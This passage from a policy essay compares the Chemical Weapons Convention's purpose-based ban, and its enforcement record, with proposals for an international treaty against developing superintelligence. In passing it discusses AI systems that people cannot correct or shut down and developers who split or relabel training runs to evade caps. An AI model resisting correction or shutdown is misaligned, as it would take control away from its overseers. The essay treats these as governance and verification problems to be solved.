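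Keeping the lists separate from the ban gives inspectors a manageable set of factories to visit without giving legal protection to a weapons programme that chooses an unlisted chemical. One drawback is that monitoring can focus too narrowly on the listed chemicals. Pearson's 2006 paper *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* quotes a warning from the chemical weapons researcher Julian Perry Robinson that the OPCW's staff were "sighted only towards" 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals. Even the last row of the table does not cover chlorine gas, because the row includes only organic compounds and chlorine is an element.

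### From the failed bans of the 1920s to the 1993 text

Diplomats reached this design after simpler ones failed. In 1922, experts at the Washington Naval Conference concluded that they could not restrict the manufacture of particular gases, because several had large and growing peacetime uses. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that they also thought it impossible to prohibit or supervise research into new gases. The American delegation overrode its own experts and secured a treaty article against gas warfare, but the treaty never entered into force.

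Three years later, at a conference on the arms trade, US Senator Theodore Burton proposed banning exports of gases "intended or designed" for war. The conference's technical committee asked scientists whether anyone could tell these gases apart from ordinary goods. They replied that industry used all the necessary materials every day, and one added that a country could convert its chemical factories to war production almost overnight. Countries without a chemical industry also objected that an export ban would leave them at the mercy of those with one. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes how the delegates gave up on an export ban and agreed to ban use instead. The resulting Geneva Protocol left states free to make and stockpile gas.

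The main elements of the criterion appeared at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934. A committee of fourteen states refused to list substances and wanted a definition that would also cover any discovered later. It reasoned in the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932) that chemicals become weapons "only in virtue of the use that is made of them". It also refused to exempt milder gases, partly because a ranking by harmfulness "would need to be kept constantly up to date". Treaty drafters now face the same burden with a compute cap.

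The committee exempted the poisonous fumes that explosives give off from its definition, because nobody could prevent them without banning explosives. A government might have used that exemption to disguise a gas shell as an ordinary one, so the committee made it depend on purpose and condemned any change to an explosive that was designed to increase the fumes.

Britain turned these ideas into treaty language in the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). Article 52 banned peacetime preparations for chemical warfare, as the Soviet delegation had urged the year before. Article 53 banned substances suited only to chemical warfare, apart from small amounts for research and protection. For substances that also had peaceful uses, it banned possession only "with intent to use them" in violation of the treaty.

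Under this wording, an accuser would have had to prove hostile intent whenever a state could claim a peaceful use for the material. The Chemical Weapons Convention later reversed this by treating every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder had a permitted purpose. Slides from The Trench (2018) trace the idea of a general prohibition with listed exemptions to work in the 1930s. The British text suggests that drafters had not yet fully applied this idea to materials with both peaceful and hostile uses.

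After the disarmament conference failed, the idea next appeared in the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain proposed a draft in 1969. A British minister told Parliament that the version agreed in 1971 was similar in content but came directly from a Soviet redraft (Hansard, 1971). According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts on 5 August 1971, and negotiators finished within eight weeks.

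Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Pearson (2004), in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions*, identifies these words as the general purpose criterion. The convention had no verification provisions, which made agreement easier and left the assessment of purpose largely to governments.

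The negotiators of the chemical convention also wanted inspections, and they took much longer than those of the biological treaty. Disarmament negotiators in Geneva discussed a complete ban from 1961, received a formal mandate to negotiate one in 1983, and produced a near-final draft in 1992. Countries signed the convention in January 1993. It kept the biological treaty's language on types and quantities and added explicit lists of permitted purposes and of chemicals to inspect.

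### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Reports of chlorine attacks began the following spring. Because chlorine was on no Schedule, people repeatedly asked whether it was a chemical weapon, including while the OPCW was investigating an attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* says it is one if someone releases it in war, in a terrorist attack or in any other act meant to harm people or animals.

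In January 2023, the OPCW's attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma, killing 43 people. The team could reach that finding without any state first having to amend a list of chemicals.

Some people still mistake the convention's Schedules for the full scope of its ban. Chlorine is not in the Schedules, but the ban covers it fully. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* (Heydenrych, 2025), an article in a chemists' magazine, gives chlorine as an example of a harmful chemical that the convention does not cover, though it then notes that the convention forbids using toxic chemicals to harm people.

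The criterion helped much less in finding the weapons before anyone used them. A cylinder of chlorine at an air base looks like one at a waterworks, and Syria could easily explain the purchase. Fins or a frame for dropping the cylinder from an aircraft would be good evidence of its purpose, but only if an inspector was there to see them, and in practice the proof came from the attacks.

The criterion added little to the law on the attacks themselves, since the Geneva Protocol already banned gas in war. The convention also made it illegal to store chlorine or prepare cylinders for such an attack, but nobody managed to enforce those prohibitions in time.

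Enforcement after the attacks was slow too. In 2016, a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held Syrian government forces responsible for three chlorine attacks. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate in 2017, and the attack on Douma followed the next spring. States parties then gave the OPCW the power to identify attackers itself. They suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, seven years after the first reports of chlorine attacks.

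### Novichok agents

Novichoks are a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. The Schedules did not list them when the convention entered into force, although Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, had already made its existence public.

In March 2018, attackers put one of these agents on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter Yulia survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

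The legal question was easy because the agent was a toxic chemical and attempted murder is not a permitted purpose. The Geneva Protocol would have helped little, since it bans use in war and Britain and Russia were at peace. The purpose criterion clearly extended the law here, and it covered a chemical that was not on the lists.

The agent would have been hard to find before the attack, because a small laboratory making an unlisted agent would not appear in any routine declaration. The lowest threshold for declaring a plant that makes unlisted chemicals is 30 tonnes a year, while a few grams of nerve agent can kill many people. After the attack, Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance. The OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but did not establish who had made it.

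In November 2019, the states parties agreed to add several groups of chemicals, including Novichok agents, to Schedule 1, which carries the strictest rules on production, transfer and declaration. This was the first time they had extended the Schedules. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

The new list soon proved incomplete. On 20 August 2020, within eleven weeks of the list taking effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found that his samples contained a nerve agent similar in structure to the newly listed chemicals but not on any Schedule. The general purpose criterion covered that agent without another amendment.

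No one has stood trial for the Salisbury attack, even though the convention covered the chemical and now lists it. British prosecutors have charged three Russian suspects, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. Many governments expelled Russian diplomats and some imposed sanctions, which they could have done without the convention. But the convention's definition left little room to argue that the chemical was lawful.

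### Drugs that act on the brain

The criterion has worked less well when a state admits what it did and claims its purpose was permitted. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the building before storming it, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol's effects. Russia said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. British government scientists later found traces of two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing and in a urine sample.

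These drugs act on the central nervous system and can make people unconscious or stop their breathing. They are clearly toxic chemicals under Article II, so the dispute was about whether "law enforcement" in Article II(9) covers such an operation.

The wording partly supports a broad reading. It permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which implies that police may use some chemicals for other law enforcement purposes. On a narrower reading, those purposes exclude knocking out a crowd with an aerosol that may kill. The drugs in such aerosols do not meet the definition of riot control agents, whose effects must wear off shortly after exposure. The broad reading would also let governments develop and stockpile these aerosols and train units to use them, as long as they called the programme policing. That would create much the same grey area the chairman warned about in 1992.

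The condition about types and quantities could not settle this, because if incapacitating a theatre full of people was a permitted purpose, then enough drug to do it was a permitted quantity. Parties can use the condition to show that a claim to an agreed purpose is false, but not to determine which purposes they have agreed to.

The states parties could have addressed the question at their first review conference in 2003, six months after the siege. They reaffirmed that the convention covers all toxic chemicals. But Pearson concluded that they had failed to confront the threat from "non-lethal" agents, and warned of dangers if governments did not maintain the criterion.

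The convention's member states took a position in December 2021, nineteen years after the Moscow theatre siege. By 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, they decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia voted against. Because the convention defines weapons by purpose, the decision also means that a state can't lawfully stockpile these chemicals for aerosolised use in law enforcement.

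The decision adds real but limited clarity. The 85 states that voted in favour are fewer than half of the parties, and a government that opposed it may continue to defend its own reading. Hospitals still need powerful anaesthetics, so inspectors would have to infer a stockpile's purpose from amounts and equipment. A large stock of carfentanil would be easier to judge than one of ordinary fentanyl, because vets need only tiny amounts of carfentanil to sedate large animals.

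### Who looks for the weapons that nobody declares

In all three cases, the chemical or the way someone obtained it fell outside routine international inspection. The convention relies on national governments to fill most of this gap. Article VI requires each state to ensure that people on its territory make, hold and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. States must therefore write the criterion into domestic law and find ways to apply it to thousands of ordinary chemicals.

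Pearson argued in 2006 that governments had given this task relatively little attention, and proposed using information that other regulators already collected. Under chemical safety programmes, companies report what they produce, in what amounts and how toxic it is. A national authority could search these records for toxic gases and volatile liquids, decide which ones terrorists might misuse, and require secure storage and controlled access for them. It would then report its actions to the OPCW.

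This is a practical way to apply a general standard in daily work without a new inspectorate. But the thresholds in safety law only loosely match the quantities that matter for weapons. Pearson estimated that a single attack with a traditional agent takes about one tonne and a militarily significant capability takes 300 tonnes. The international programme for chemicals produced in large volumes started at 1,000 tonnes a year, so a country could make 300 tonnes of an existing chemical without reaching that threshold. European rules were stricter for new chemicals, requiring some toxicity information from 10 kilograms.

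The records had large gaps. An American study cited by Pearson found that the public had no basic toxicity information for 43% of the chemicals produced in large volumes in the United States, and a full set for only 7%. Pearson also recognised that a new poison with no commercial use, such as a secret nerve agent, might never enter the reporting system.

Better records would not stop a government that breaks the convention itself. A national authority can check companies and help to stop terrorists, but it is unlikely to expose its own country's air force. Pearson's plan is therefore much more useful against theft and private misuse than against a state programme like Syria's.

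The OPCW's scientific advisers accepted in 2003 that international inspection would never cover everything, because some dangerous chemicals would remain unlisted wherever states drew the line. They considered some risk unavoidable if verification was to stay "acceptable, feasible, and affordable". That seems right, but it means the convention needs another way to investigate a suspicious site.

Challenge inspection was supposed to be the convention's "ultimate safety net", in the words of the Conference on Disarmament note. A state that suspects another can request an inspection of any site, declared or not. Under the 1992 draft, the accuser could withhold the location until 12 hours before the inspectors were due to arrive in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council could stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members voted against it within 12 hours, and only if the request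 was frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

The final treaty kept this voting rule. With 41 members on the council, 31 must vote against an inspection to block it. The British draft of 1933 instead required a two-thirds vote in favour before an investigation could take place on a state's territory against its wishes. The change means an accused government can't escape inspection just because its allies abstain.

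The power to request a challenge inspection is strong on paper, but no state is known to have used it in the nearly three decades since the convention entered into force. Even after the Salisbury poisoning, Britain requested technical assistance rather than an inspection of a suspected laboratory in Russia.

This restraint has several plausible explanations. An inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and might appear to clear the accused. The accused state could also respond with its own request. The 1992 draft allowed up to 120 hours before inspectors got access in difficult cases, which is long enough to remove a small quantity of chemicals. The inspected state could then restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, although it had to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance.

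The threat of inspection may still deter some violations, though nobody can count the weapons programmes that governments decided not to start. The deterrent probably weakens as decades pass without anyone using it. The convention gives the Executive Council a role after an inspection, but the chairman's compromise deliberately avoided requiring a formal verdict on compliance.

In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of scientific advisers warned that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals, and noted that automated laboratories could change the usual signs of a weapons programme. The criterion will cover any new poison these tools produce, but inspectors who look for familiar ingredients, specialists and factories may miss it.

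By the end of August 2024, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles. Heydenrych stresses that this covers only what states declared, and reports that about 70% of import and export data can't be verified. In Syria, for example, after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in chemical weapons work, far more than his government had declared. The change of government gave inspectors a realistic chance to examine them, eleven years after Syria accepted the ban.

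## Whether a purpose test can work for AI development

None of the published drafts bans AI development by purpose in the way the Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals. The clause below is an illustration of how a drafter might copy the convention's form:

> 1. Each Party prohibits the development, possession and use of AI systems unless they are intended for purposes not prohibited under this Treaty and the type and scale of the development fit those purposes.
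> 2. Purposes not prohibited are (a) medical, scientific, industrial, educational and other peaceful purposes; (b) research into protection against dangerous AI systems; and (c) military and law enforcement purposes that do not depend on artificial superintelligence.
> 3. Creating artificial superintelligence is a prohibited purpose, whatever the developer intends to use it for.

Under paragraph 1, every AI system is illegal unless its developer has a permitted purpose, so in theory a company must be able to justify even a spellchecker. The convention treats pesticides the same way, with little trouble for their makers. But the convention starts from toxicity, which scientists can measure, and AI has no comparable property that identifies the systems worth worrying about. Scher and colleagues concede that their own definition of AI may be too broad, because it doesn't clearly exclude spellcheckers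 and image recognition.

### How compute returns as evidence

The convention requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit its claimed purpose. In the illustrative clause, "type" would cover the training data, the methods and how far the system acts on its own, and "scale" would mostly mean compute.

Suppose that earlier models for reading chest X-rays took about 10^20 FLOP to train. If a company declares another such model but plans a run of 10^23 FLOP, inspectors could fairly ask why it needs a thousand times as much compute, without having to read the managers' emails. They could also check the training data, since a model trained only on X-ray images won't learn to write software.

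To make these comparisons, the agency would need to know how much compute each purpose normally takes, and these amounts would fall as methods improved. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the X-ray model will take only about 10^19 FLOP two years later, and a company that still declares 10^20 will be declaring nine times what it needs. The agency would therefore have to keep many numbers up to date, whereas a compute cap has only one.

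Comparing the amount of compute with its stated purpose does not work for general assistants. Their makers can always use more compute, because a better assistant sells better, so no amount is clearly out of proportion to the purpose. Chemical inspectors face the same difficulty with chlorine. A drafter could set a ceiling for general systems, but that would be a compute cap again.

Something similar happened in the EU. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers first based the AI Act on the context in which people use a system. When large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules with thresholds for training compute. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* disputes that this showed the law was obsolete and argues that the law adapted. Both accounts are compatible with the narrower point that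 a purpose test also needed a numerical threshold once systems had no single purpose.

The MIRI draft instead starts with the cap and lets its technical body make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions can allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, exceptions need a two-thirds vote of the council. Such exceptions are much easier to administer than a general test of purpose, because the developer has to ask for one and the agency can refuse.

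### The analogy with chemicals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes the basic case for the comparison. Many ingredients and factories used for chemical weapons also have civilian uses, and the infrastructure behind useful AI can likewise serve catastrophic ends. To get from there to a ban by purpose, one needs an argument like this:

1. Inspectors can tell harmful purposes from harmless ones.
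2. The harm comes from the use that somebody intends.
3. The scale of an activity reveals its purpose.
4. Drafters can list the purposes they want to permit.
5. So a ban by purpose can work for AI as it does for chemicals.

The X-ray example supports the claim about scale for systems with one narrow task, but the example of the general assistant counts against it. The other claims are also more convincing for narrow systems than for general ones.

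Purposes are hard to tell apart when the same equipment serves all of them. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single training cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution about autonomous weapons, contrasts AI with chemical agents, which states could clearly identify and ban. This slightly overstates the difference, since chlorine has many peaceful uses. But someone who wants to drop a chlorine cylinder from a helicopter must at least adapt the cylinder, whereas a general AI model can move from a permitted use to a forbidden one when a user types a different instruction.

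US export controls already contain a purpose test for AI training. Under the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS), a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that a model trained on them will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppliers may not deliberately avoid finding out, and BIS publishes lists of warning signs. The activities described in the policy statement all involve training for customers headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

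This test therefore relies heavily on the customer's address, which a supplier can look up. That may be acceptable in one country's export law, but a treaty between the United States and China could hardly treat a Chinese headquarters as a sign of a forbidden purpose.

Listing the permitted purposes is difficult because a purpose can be described broadly or narrowly. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a system whose use could be described as "social media", which makes it look very general, or as "next-token prediction", which gives it only one task. A developer could therefore declare almost any language model as a tool for predicting text. The agency would have to set the level of detail, perhaps by requiring developers to list the system's tasks and how they will measure success at each.

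Research is an even more difficult item on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits it, and negotiators would presumably want an AI treaty to do the same, but in AI, research may be the dangerous stage. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion makes sense in a law about products, but in a treaty against superintelligence it would let a laboratory train a system of any strength as long as it never sold the system, and developers already keep their strongest models for internal use.

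The convention limits a similar risk by allowing each country no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, even for research and protection. An AI treaty could cap research runs in the same way, but its drafters would have to choose a number.

### Dangerous systems with permitted purposes

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not yet exist, would not have prohibited the plant, because making pesticides is a permitted purpose. Governments leave such disasters to industrial safety law. A treaty against superintelligence can't leave accidents to safety law, because they are much of what it is meant to prevent.

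The analogy is weakest here. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats loss of control as a risk inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities and absent from narrow systems. Its definition includes systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down and systems that recursively improve themselves. Neither depends on what the developer intended. A company could train a system to discover medicines, describe its plans honestly, and still lose control of the result.

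The same study counts help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among these inherent risks. The relevant intention here is that of whoever misuses the model, and that person may not have met the developer or even thought of the attack when the model was trained.

One reply is that the clause could test what a developer intends to make rather than what anyone will do with it, as paragraph 3 of the illustration does. Some companies' intentions would be easy to establish. Scher and colleagues observe that many AI laboratories state a goal of surpassing people at all cognitive tasks. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced superintelligence as its one product, and in 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Chemical companies don't advertise nerve gas to the public, so on this point AI looks easier to police than chemistry.

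Evidence of a company's purpose would probably disappear once the treaty took effect. A company could rename its division, tell its staff to talk about scientific assistants and continue the same research. Some of its managers might sincerely believe the new description. Without paragraph 3, the company would not need to hide anything. It could say that it wanted superintelligence to cure diseases, which is plainly a peaceful purpose.

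Paragraph 3 solves that problem by making a project's purpose irrelevant if it is building superintelligence. Inspectors must then decide whether a project is heading towards superintelligence, which is largely a question of capability. The purpose test still helps against a deliberate secret project if its documents leak, but it does little about developers who are careless or mistaken.

### Presuming the aim

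Both versions of the MIRI draft presume intent instead of requiring proof of it. Under Article II, AI development "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence if it lacks explicit authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV. An accuser needs evidence of the training run, its size and the lack of authorisation, and can ignore what the developer says about its goals.

Article IV already makes such a run illegal, so the presumption mainly makes the accusation more serious, because the state is then also presumed to have broken its central promise not to seek superintelligence. That could affect how others respond, since the website version raises the possibility of destroying the chips of a party that keeps violating the treaty.

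The presumption can produce odd results. If a meteorological office trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without permission, its country would be presumed to be seeking superintelligence. The article provides no way to rebut this. A better version might let the country do so by handing over the model and its records, which would also be useful to inspectors.

The wording is unclear for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which need written approval in the version by Scher and colleagues. A secret run in this range triggers the presumption only if "limits" covers the duty to get approval as well as the numerical caps. Drafters should say that it covers both, because otherwise a developer who hides an 8 × 10^23 run is in a better position than one who openly goes slightly over the cap.

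On either reading, the rule does nothing about conduct within the limits. The draft leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP without oversight, so nobody will presume that they aim at superintelligence, however capable such runs become as methods improve. Article IV does not cover a system assembled without training. In both cases, an accuser must prove that somebody sought superintelligence.

Drafters could reasonably extend the presumption to conduct that is suspicious at any scale, such as making a false declaration or concealing a project from inspectors. It would still not cover a developer who reports everything truthfully and builds something dangerous.

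### Intention or capability

Gupta and Reddie add a capability test to their definition of AI weaponisation so that it also covers honest developers. They define weaponisation as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of AI to harm bodies, computer systems or minds, to gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or to help substantially towards either result.

The definition refers to intention to separate a terrorist group's misuse from a scientist's legitimate study of poisons. But Gupta and Reddie consider intent hard to prove and insufficient for prevention, so they also count a system that can design new pathogens or find unknown software vulnerabilities as a weaponised capability, whatever its developer says. The definition does not depend on the amount of compute, so it can cover small specialised models and exclude a large model if nobody can point to a credible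 way to misuse it.

The word "immediate" limits the definition to harmful abilities that already exist or need only minor modifications. A model that monitors crops would not count if it needed substantial retraining to find military targets.

Gupta and Reddie are writing about weapons, and their definition would need a lot of work before it could be used in a treaty against superintelligence. "Asymmetric advantage in conflict" includes intelligence analysis and logistics, so a ban based on it would cover software that every modern army uses. They propose the definition to guide export controls and other rules, and they think the United States should encourage work at the frontier. The harms they list also concern what people do with AI. A system that escapes its developer's control might cause all of them, but one would have to stretch "immediate capability" to cover a system that is likely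 to become uncontrollable only after further development.

A treaty could still usefully borrow the "or" by prohibiting development that either aims at superintelligence or produces a system above a stated level of capability. Developers who built a dangerous system could not then plead lack of intent, and a deliberate project would be illegal before it succeeded. But this repair works mostly by adding a capability backstop, which the purpose test was supposed to replace. The backstop would still require capability testing, and some tests may come too late.

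### What happened to the biological convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence of how a purpose test works without inspectors. It took effect in 1975 with the Soviet Union among its founding parties. By then the Soviet government was expanding a secret weapons programme, much of it run through Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme.

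In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions the next year, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

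The legal definition was adequate here, but the convention gave outsiders no right to inspect. Nobody could have justified weapons-grade anthrax on that scale as vaccine research, so anyone who saw the quantities would have known the purpose. The decisive evidence came from people who had worked in the programme, which is a strong reason for an AI treaty to protect whistleblowers, as the MIRI draft does.

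A lack of verification can also hurt a state that has done nothing wrong. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, Nuclear Threat Initiative) recounts that Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from aircraft. The parties could not even agree whether the Biological Weapons Convention covered insects. In 2022, Russia alleged at the Security Council that the United States was backing biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other countries rejected this as disinformation, but there was no standing inspectorate to settle the matter.

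Governments have tried to fill the gap. Talks on a binding verification protocol collapsed in 2001. A new working group began in 2022, but the parties still disagree on whether verification should be binding.

### Inferring intent from conduct

Bijl and colleagues would keep the convention's definition and judge laboratories by signs an auditor can observe. In their framework, auditors score four indicators from tier 1 (good practice) to tier 4 (signs of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence). The average gives the laboratory's overall tier, and tier 4 could justify a formal investigation. The table adds a possible AI equivalent for each indicator.

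| Indicator | Warning sign in a laboratory | Possible warning sign at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | High-risk agents with no good reason to hold them | Far more compute or broader data than the declared product needs |
| Executive oversight | No biosafety committee | Nobody with the authority to stop a training run |
| Negligence | Missing risk assessments | No general capability tests on a specialised model |
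| Transparency | Refusing audits, or vague research aims | Undeclared runs, or "research" as the only stated purpose |

The framework deliberately does not distinguish malice from carelessness. Bijl and colleagues admit that this blurs the line between accidents and violations. For superintelligence, that is more an advantage than a drawback, because a careless project may be as dangerous as a hostile one. A government can also accept a low grade more easily than an accusation that it is building weapons.

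Averaging the scores seems like a mistake, at least for a treaty. A laboratory that refuses every audit but appears excellent on the other three indicators would score 4, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 1.75. That is better than tier 2, which the framework describes as likely peaceful. A competent secret programme might get the same scores. Letting a single score of 4 trigger an inquiry would be safer.

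Nobody has tested the framework in practice, and Bijl and colleagues note that the convention has none of the trained auditors or data systems the framework would need. Companies and governments with secrets to protect also worry about audits. They would worry more in AI, where evidence of purpose includes training data, product plans and internal messages. Daley, who writes about a treaty to monitor training runs, describes how such worries can escalate. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, its rival remains uncertain and demands more access, and the demand increases the first state's fear of spying.

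States sometimes deal with this problem by leaving what is hard to verify out of the treaty. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could not always use instruments alone to distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators would probably find it much easier to agree on inspections that count a developer's chips than on inspections that establish its purpose.

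### The four cases

The company behind the efficient run wants to sell a cheaper product, which is a peaceful purpose. The run's 8 × 10^23 FLOP is modest for a general model, so its scale raises no suspicion either. The run would presumably score tier 1 on all four INTENT indicators. MIRI's presumption doesn't apply if the run has approval. Only the capability half of a rule like Gupta and Reddie's could stop the company, and only if the treaty set the capability threshold low enough.

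The clause covers the system assembled from existing models because paragraph 1 applies to all development, whether or not it involves training. This is an advantage over a compute cap. But the system's legality still depends on its purpose, and evidence from the scale of computation is harder to collect. Daley notes that computation at the time of use can add new capabilities without a new training run. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the computation used to run the system with the tasks its developer declared, and a busy commercial service may use just as much computation.

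The purpose test gives the wrong answer, or at least no help, in the case of the hospital supplier. The supplier meant to build a medical model and did. Its 5 × 10^23 FLOP might look excessive for reading X-rays, but a medical model that answers doctors' questions must also learn ordinary language. The illustrative clause also covers possession and use, so the supplier's purpose still matters after training. If it starts selling the model as a general research assistant, the agency can ask whether that is permitted. If it keeps the model in hospitals, its purpose remains lawful, but a thief who copied the model would have a generally capable system.

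Intent matters most in the case of the divided run. The final product may be entirely innocent, so a test of what the managers want to build could clear them, even though the only evident benefit of splitting the run is that each half stays below the cap. MIRI's presumption would apply if inspectors could treat the halves as one unauthorised run, but the draft has no rule for adding them up. To cover the managers' conduct, a treaty has to test the purpose of the arrangement, as tax law does, as well as the purpose of the AI.

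## How tax law deals with arrangements that keep to the letter

Tax authorities have dealt with arrangements like the divided run for about a century. Tax codes contain many thresholds and definitions, and taxpayers pay advisers to help them stay on the favourable side while changing their actual business as little as possible. Courts, and later legislatures, responded with general doctrines that let a judge look past the form of an arrangement to its purpose and effect.

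### From Gregory to the economic substance test

In 1928, Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities that belonged to United Mortgage, a company she owned. If United Mortgage had passed the shares to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. US law made an exception for shares that a company distributed as part of a reorganisation. Moving assets to another company under the same control could be enough to count as one.

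Gregory set up a company, Averill, on 18 September. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to it. Averill did no other business. On 24 September it dissolved and passed the shares to Gregory, who sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

These steps met every element of the statutory definition, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Gregory in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). The judges accepted that anyone may use lawful means to pay less tax, and that a real reorganisation would have qualified whatever her motive. They asked whether what she had done was "the thing which the statute intended". Congress had written the exception for companies that were reorganising a business, and Gregory had only moved shares through a company that existed solely for that purpose.

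The same distinction would matter under a compute cap. Every law-abiding developer will want to stay under the cap, so wanting to stay under it can't be an offence in itself.

American courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o), as Preng, Webber and Vasquez recount in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (2026). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

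- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it other than saving that tax.

A transaction must meet both conditions, so the government wins if the transaction fails either one. The taxpayer then owes the tax and a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. Hodes and Silva (2026), in *Codified Economic Substance*, describe the penalty as strict liability, so an honest mistake is no defence.

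In April 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the statute to a much larger scheme in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, was selling its stake in a Belgian subsidiary to its own British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. It could treat the gain as a deductible dividend up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings, so it used transactions between related companies to create $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. These earnings would normally have been taxable, but only if the subsidiary had an American owner on the last day of the year, and Liberty Global sold its stake on 28 December. The plan, codenamed Project Soy, went through sixteen versions and took four days to carry out.

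Liberty Global admitted that the preparatory steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. But it argued that it had complied with the mechanics of the code, and that some steps, such as forming a company, were basic business transactions beyond the doctrine's scope. The court disagreed and assessed the whole project, because the statute defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. It reasoned that planners could otherwise protect any scheme by including an ordinary step. Inspectors facing the divided run would also need the power to assess both halves together, because each half alone looks like an ordinary run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

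The US Treasury had already tried to close this loophole with a specific regulation, issued in 2019 and applied retroactively to the start of 2018. A district court struck the regulation down because officials had skipped the required public consultation, but the general doctrine then blocked the deduction anyway. Liberty Global's admissions made the case unusually easy, however, and managers who divide a training run are unlikely to admit that the division was pointless.

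Sixteen years after Congress codified the doctrine, American courts still disagree about when it applies, because the statute applies only where the doctrine "is relevant" and does not define relevance. The Tenth Circuit majority found it relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. Judge Allison Eid objected that this gives the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it dislikes. In August, the court refused to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. Eid's new dissent, published with the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), cites *Patel*, a 2025 Tax Court decision that treats relevance as a separate question that judges settle by looking at earlier cases.

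### Canada's test, step by step

Canada has had a GAAR since 1988. Its courts ask three questions, set out here as the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985) has framed them since its 2024 amendments:

1. Did the taxpayer gain a tax benefit, such as a lower or later tax bill?
2. Did the benefit come from an avoidance transaction, meaning one for which obtaining the benefit was among the main purposes?
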